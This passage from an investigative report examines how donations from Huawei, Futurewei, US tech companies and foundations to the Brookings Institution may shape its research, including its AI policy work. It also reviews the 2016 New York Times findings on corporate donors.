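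If Posen is right about that, the Peterson Institute avoided the problem Brookings had with the safe-city paper, because Huawei did not sponsor a Peterson study of its own market. But outsiders can't trace where Huawei's money went. Brookings' arrangement carried more risk of bias, but it produced a public paper whose footnotes anyone can check. Posen gave a date and a reason for ending the relationship, which is more than the Brookings paper and donor list provide.

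### What Brookings published later

In April 2021 Brookings presented two reports on Huawei and China's telecommunications ambitions, one titled "Huawei meets history". Its announcement, *Examining China's telecommunications ambitions* (2021), presented Chinese telecommunications as a strategic question and cited US concern about Huawei equipment in American and allied networks. Brookings therefore probably had no general ban in 2021 on work that Huawei would dislike.

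The 2021 panel *Examining China's Telecommunications Ambitions* provides very little evidence about 2017. According to its transcript, two of the three panellists came from Horizon Advisory, an outside firm, and the third had been a temporary Defense Department extern at Brookings' East Asia centre. None of them belonged to the Center for Technology Innovation. Washington's view of Huawei had also hardened by then, so criticising the company took less courage. Comparing what West's centre wrote about police surveillance before, during and after Huawei's support would be a better test.

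### Would today's rules catch a similar gift?

Brookings now says that it takes no money from the Chinese government. That statement doesn't cover Chinese companies, so it would still be true if Huawei donated again. Huawei's money also wouldn't count towards the share of funding that Brookings says comes from foreign governments, unless Brookings treated the company as an arm of the state.

A gift through Futurewei would be even harder to classify, because someone reading a donor list might take the California-based firm for an ordinary American company. Public relations firms that worked for Futurewei have registered under FARA and identified Huawei as the foreign principal that ultimately benefited, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). A 2023 filing described Futurewei as a wholly owned subsidiary of Huawei, while a 2025 filing described it as a "U.S. company" and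 an "affiliate".

Whether Brookings applied its tests for foreign funders would therefore depend on whether it classified donors by where they are incorporated or by who owns them. Ownership is the better criterion, because a parent company can choose which subsidiary makes the donation.

The safe-city paper would pass several of the current rules because it was public, it acknowledged its funder, and its authors took responsibility for the conclusions. The ban on anonymous corporate gifts should also put Huawei's name on the donor list today. It is less clear that the Kuala Lumpur launch would pass, because the rules bar Brookings staff from promoting a donor's interests and Huawei used the event to sell its products. The rules mostly concern who controls a paper's conclusions, but this paper's worst fault was its evidence. A requirement to label any source that comes from the funder would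 have addressed that more directly.

Brookings would have more reason to refuse Futurewei's money now. In September 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Futurewei about its work in the United States. They alleged that the company had placed people with Huawei ties in leading roles at technical standards bodies, and that its chief scientist had chaired a group where Huawei promoted "New IP", a redesign of the internet that critics called authoritarian. They noted that the US Air Force had suspended Futurewei from federal contracting in 2020. They also cited a 2018 civil complaint that accused the company of telling employees to register under fake company names for a Facebook meeting that had barred Huawei.

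The committee also complained of Futurewei's "problematic engagement with U.S. policy institutions". Its main examples were the Internet Society, which Futurewei joined in 2020 as Huawei dropped off the membership list, and the Linux Foundation, where Futurewei sponsored a 2023 report against the dominance of Apple and Google. Sponsoring a report under a respected organisation's name resembles what Huawei did at Brookings, but the body of the letter doesn't mention Brookings. The letter contains allegations and requests for documents, not findings.

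These ownership tests would not apply to John Thornton, an American former chairman of Brookings whose ties to China have also drawn criticism. The Washington Free Beacon reported that he had given Brookings at least $16 million since 2004, including $5 million to form its China Center, and that in 2018 he organised a group of Wall Street bankers to maintain a dialogue with their Chinese counterparts. The Free Beacon took the sums from Brookings' annual reports, so the criticism concerns his interests in China, not secrecy about his gifts.

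## How much do technology companies give, and does it affect the AI work?

American technology companies have given Brookings more than the six-figure donations attributed to Huawei, and they have a direct stake in what its scholars write about AI rules, competition and privacy. Their gifts vary widely from year to year. The table shows the donation bands for four of the largest companies in Brookings' fiscal 2025 list and in two half-year lists it prepared for the House.

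| Company | July–December 2022 | Fiscal 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $4,999 (AmazonSmile Foundation) | $500,000–$999,999 | $500,000–$999,999 |
| Google | $500,000–$999,999 | Not listed | $500,000–$999,999 (Google.org) |
| Meta | $250,000–$499,999 | $250,000–$499,999 | Under $500,000, if anything |
| Microsoft | $2 million or more | $100,000–$249,999 | Under $500,000, if anything |

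Google does not appear on Brookings's fiscal 2025 donor list, and Microsoft appears as a fairly minor donor. Yet in six months of 2022, according to Brookings, Microsoft, Google and Meta together gave at least $2.75 million, more than Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have given in all of fiscal 2025. Multi-year grants may explain the swings, if Brookings lists them when the money arrives. The 2022 list also includes in-kind donations, so part of Microsoft's contribution could have been software or services.

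In late 2025, the Canva Foundation, the charitable arm of an Australian design-software company, was a larger donor to Brookings than Amazon or Google, giving between $1 million and $1,999,999.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the fiscal 2025 list, and neither gave $500,000 or more in the second half of 2025. Because of the ban on anonymous corporate gifts, neither company can be among the anonymous donors, though one of their employees or investors could be. But some of the companies in the table have invested in them. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a Brookings paper about either AI developer may affect a donor's interests.

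### What share of the budget is it?

The fiscal 2025 gifts from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft totaled between $0.85 million and $1.75 million, or 1.1% to 2.2% of the contributions, grants and contracts that Brookings received. Including the eleven other technology companies on the list, among them Qualcomm, Salesforce, Netflix and the chipmaker TSMC, raises the range to 1.7% to 3.5%. Brookings as a whole could manage without this money.

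Donations from technology companies could matter more to a single programme than to Brookings as a whole. The Center for Technology Innovation belongs to the Governance Studies programme, which spent $14.1 million in fiscal 2025. If all the donations from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had gone to that programme, they would have equalled 6% to 12% of its spending. Brookings doesn't disclose how much of the money went there, and Amazon also has reasons to support work on cities or employment.

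The programme's share matters more because scholars depend on the budget closest to them. If Amazon withdrew a gift of $500,000, Brookings would lose about 0.6% of its contributions, but a research centre that had relied on the money might have to cut several posts, possibly those of the people who write about Amazon. Even the Governance Studies figure is probably too broad, since the programme also works on elections and government reform, but the accounts give no separate budget for the Center for Technology Innovation.

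Brookings knows which programmes its corporate gifts support. Talbott (2016), in *New York Times Allegations and Response*, stated that a solar company had made only one gift, $50,000 in general support for Governance Studies, and that the scholars in another programme who studied rooftop solar had not known about it. Brookings could publish the same information about gifts from Amazon and Google.

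### Who pays for the AI research?

The annual report doesn't match donors to research centres, so it doesn't show who funds the Center for Technology Innovation. The Brookings page introducing AIET describes the initiative's aims and names seven centres involved in AI research, including the Center for Technology Innovation and the John L. Thornton China Center, but doesn't name any funders.

Some donors publish more specific details of their grants. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI and labor initiative* (2025) records a grant of $400,000 to Brookings for February 2025 to January 2027. The Sloan Foundation (2026) lists $100,000 for a pilot project, led by the Brookings fellow Jacob Taylor, on using AI to help groups solve complex problems.

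Google's money has the clearest connection to AI policy. In 2023 the company set up a $20 million fund for research on AI, and Allwork.Space (2023), relaying a TechCrunch report, named Brookings among the first recipients. The fund's announcement listed topics such as bias, misinformation, security and the future of work. Johnson, who heads Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, later announced another $15 million from Google.org for think tanks and universities (*Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). Google.org's gift to Brookings in late 2025 may have come from this fund.

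*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a 2024 Brookings commentary, names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the funders of Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, gave Brookings between $250,000 and $499,999 in the second half of 2022. Minderoo gave between $1 million and $1,999,999 in fiscal 2025, though Brookings doesn't say how much of that, if any, was for the dialogue.

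The money paid for regular meetings in neutral countries between American and Chinese experts from outside government. By February 2024 the experts had met nine times and begun a joint glossary of military AI terms. For the glossary, they compared their governments' published definitions and did not try to agree on new ones. They had also agreed on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which their presidents endorsed later that year.

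Neither funder is an AI company, but Minderoo's founder, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, has a commercial interest in relations with China because his company, Fortescue, sells most of its iron ore there. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) lists him to give welcoming remarks at a January 2025 webinar on AI and security with American and Chinese speakers. A speaking slot is a visible benefit for a donor, but it isn't evidence that he influenced what the experts discussed. He could also want less risk of war for the same reasons as anyone else.

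Advocacy groups have also given money. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, gave between $250,000 and $499,999 in fiscal 2025, the same range as Meta. AIET has a similar cause. It argues that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure" and complains of a lack of standard methods for testing AI. AIET would be a natural recipient, but Brookings doesn't say where the money went. AIET's director, Elham Tabassi, probably also held this view before she came to Brookings, since she had already written the US government's widely used framework for managing AI risk.

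In the second half of 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism gave Brookings between $100,000 and $249,999, and Open Philanthropy gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Both belong to a movement that worries about catastrophic risks from AI, though it has many other causes and Brookings may have used the money for one of those. Schmidt Futures, founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, also gave between $50,000 and $99,999. A foundation or advocacy group can want a particular AI policy as much as a company does, though critics of technology money at Brookings usually mean corporate money.

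### What do individual publications disclose?

The 2024 commentary on the US-China dialogue names its two funders in the second sentence. It ends with a standard statement that Brookings is "supported by a diverse array of funders", but readers would have learned very little from that statement alone.

Two years later, Ryan Hass, director of the China Center, and R. David Edelman, a nonresident senior fellow based at MIT, discussed their seven years of experience with the dialogue in a podcast episode recorded at a United Nations conference in Switzerland. The transcript of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) doesn't name a funder. If Berggruen and Minderoo were still paying for the dialogue, Brookings should have told listeners, since the episode was largely about work they had paid for.

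Neither publication discusses a corporate donor, so we can't use them to judge whether Brookings treats such donors gently. In the podcast, Edelman made an argument that AI companies would like. He described AI as "a private sector invention", warned that intergovernmental bodies generally exclude companies and civil society, and doubted that international organisations could keep up with the technology. He was answering people at the conference who wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But his argument also supports a role for civil society groups, including ones hostile to the companies, and nothing connects it to a donor.

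Other Brookings work is less comfortable for the industry. Its annual report highlights research on algorithmic bias, on low-paid workers in poorer countries who label data for AI, and on how open-source development affects market concentration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, cited one of the bias papers in a 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI. Brookings therefore probably has no general ban on work that technology companies dislike. But it chose these examples for a report that also thanks its donors and asks for new ones, so it had an obvious reason to choose work that looks independent.

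A handful of publications is too few to measure bias. A proper test would cover every paper in which the Center for Technology Innovation discusses Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, and have readers rate each one without knowing who had funded Brookings that year. The ratings could then be compared with changes in donations. Microsoft's giving fell from at least $2 million in six months to less than $250,000 in a year, while Amazon's rose from almost nothing to at least $500,000. If the same scholars grew harsher about Microsoft and kinder about Amazon over that period, that would be fairly good evidence of influence, although the companies' own conduct also changed.

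### The Financial Times analysis

In 2022 the *Financial Times* argued that technology companies were funding foreign policy think tanks in order to fight antitrust law. It examined gifts from Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple to Brookings, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for a New American Security and the Hudson Institute. According to Protothema's summary of the *FT* article, the total rose from at least $625,000 in 2017–18 to at least $1.2 million in 2019–20.

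Those figures are the lower limits of the giving bands. The upper limits were $1.2 million for the earlier period and $2.7 million for the later one. Because the two ranges meet at $1.2 million, the bands alone don't quite prove that giving rose. It probably did, since otherwise almost every gift would have to have been near the top of its band in the first period and near the bottom in the second. These sums also look small beside later ones. Microsoft, which the analysis left out, gave Brookings more in the second half of 2022 than the minimum that the four companies gave all four institutes in 2019–20.

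The Financial Times said the companies wanted to promote the argument that stricter competition rules would benefit China. Its example, according to iThinkDifferent's *Apple and other tech giants trying to curb antitrust legislation*, was a September 2021 letter in which 12 former national security officials urged Congress to stop work on new antitrust bills. Google replied that it had openly supported groups "from across the political spectrum" for more than a decade. Facebook, Amazon and Apple did not comment.

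Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) reported the objections to the letter. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, said Facebook and Google had used the same arguments for years to avoid regulation. He argued that the lack of competition was itself slowing innovation and threatening national security. Axios added that the letter ignored China's own crackdown on its technology companies, which complicates the argument that regulation at home will hand the lead to China.

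The companies stood to gain from the letter, but this is weak evidence about Brookings. A Brookings paper that made the antitrust argument, by an author supported by a company grant, would connect its funding with that argument. Neither Protothema nor iThinkDifferent mentions such a paper. Former security officials may also hold this view on their own, in which case a company only has to find them and fund their next project.

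Privacy legislation had raised a similar concern. Bloomberg Law looked at seven think tanks that worked on privacy, including Brookings, and counted $1.5 million in donations to them over the 18 months to December 2018. It thought the true total was much higher because exact contributions were hard to establish.

### What the internal documents showed in 2016

The most detailed evidence about corporate donors comes from Brookings' own files. In August 2016, *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* (Lipton and Williams, 2016) drew on thousands of pages of memos and correspondence that The New York Times and the New England Center for Investigative Reporting had obtained. WGBH (2016) published the investigation in collaboration with the Times. Most of the Brookings documents came from the Metropolitan Policy Program, which studies cities, so they are only indirectly relevant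 to AI.

The worst case for Brookings involved Lennar, a home builder with an $8 billion redevelopment project in San Francisco. Lennar gave Brookings $400,000 from 2010 onwards. Brookings named the project one of the country's three most "transformative investments" and made the executive in charge of it a nonresident senior fellow. In 2014, while asking Lennar for another $50,000, Brookings offered to "provide public validation of San Francisco's efforts" through the media. This comes close to selling an endorsement, even if the scholars sincerely admired the project.

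In his reply, Talbott conceded that some language in the agreement with Lennar was inappropriate, that Brookings should have found an independent way to check its choice of projects, and that scholars should have disclosed Lennar's funding when they appeared at events with its executives. He maintained that the project deserved the attention, and pointed out that planning organisations had praised it too. Brookings had not renewed the executive's unpaid fellowship, and had tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in 2015, before the reporters showed it the documents.

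The investigation's most serious claim was that think tanks discussed likely conclusions with donors before the research was complete, and that donors' comments on drafts helped shape final reports. The claim was based on documents from more than a dozen institutions. In the clearest example, a shipbuilder that had paid the Hudson Institute $100,000 for a study of aircraft carriers received regular briefings and could suggest revisions to early drafts. The article quoted no comparable document about a Brookings study.

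Talbott answered that the reporters had produced no evidence that this claim applied to Brookings, and the published article contains none. But he denied only that scholars share drafts with donors "in order to help corporate lobbying efforts", which leaves open whether they share them for other reasons. He also said that scholars consult a wide range of people during their research, including "in some cases, donors".

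He cited a clause in Brookings' gift agreements that gives its scholars the final decision on the research agenda, content, staff and use of publications. The clause is useful because it covers the choice of subject as well as the findings, but it can't prevent a programme from proposing only research that a company is likely to fund.

Hitachi, the Japanese technology conglomerate, is the best comparison with Huawei. It gave Brookings $1.8 million over a decade. An internal memo recorded nine meetings in six months between Hitachi executives and Brookings staff, who were working together on how to define "smart city". Brookings also reviewed Hitachi's US marketing and sales strategy, according to the Times. Talbott said Brookings had reviewed a draft Hitachi paper on smart cities, and that it did the same for organisations that gave nothing.

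Talbott's stronger point was that Brookings scholars had publicly disagreed with the industry. Two of them wrote in 2014 that "our technology-first approach has failed the city of the future". Another article said that for a private firm, a smart city "is often whatever that firm happens to be selling". Hitachi's money evidently didn't stop these scholars from criticising the kind of product the company sold, though their target was the industry in general and Talbott had chosen the quotations.

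The documents are more damaging on access and publicity. Brookings often assured donors, including Microsoft, of "donation benefits" such as events that brought executives together with government officials. The bank JPMorgan Chase gave $15.5 million, mostly for a joint project on cities and trade. The contract said Brookings would control the conclusions and would not help the bank win business. But a 2014 memo listed more than 100 media reports about the project's events, 90% of which mentioned JPMorgan. Another memo, about a dinner with the bank's executives, said "we need to do a better job tying it back to JPMC".

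Brookings first responded by accusing the Times of cherry-picking phrases, as Fortune (2016) reported the next day. Talbott later said that many of the phrases came from early drafts and brainstorming, and that Brookings' guidelines barred the bank's employees from being quoted in press releases about research. The explanation fits some of the memos better than others, since a count of how often journalists had mentioned the donor isn't brainstorming.

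Talbott also denied that Brookings lobbies for donors or asks officials to meet them. This is hard to reconcile with Bruce Jones's 2010 offer to help arrange a meeting for a Norwegian official, though the denial may have been true of companies, or of Brookings' policy by 2016. Talbott largely accepted the facts about KKR, an investment firm that gave $450,000. The Times said Brookings had agreed to introduce a KKR executive to community leaders in Philadelphia and Detroit, where the firm was considering property deals. Talbott replied that staff routinely made such introductions whether or not anyone had donated.

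Access could matter at least as much to an AI company, because officials are still deciding how to regulate its products. AIET's TechPolicy bridge project brings together people from technology, policy, civil society and universities. Such meetings can be useful to everyone who attends, including officials who need to understand the technology. Publishing the guest lists alongside the project's funders would let outsiders see whether companies that give to Brookings are invited more often than those that don't.
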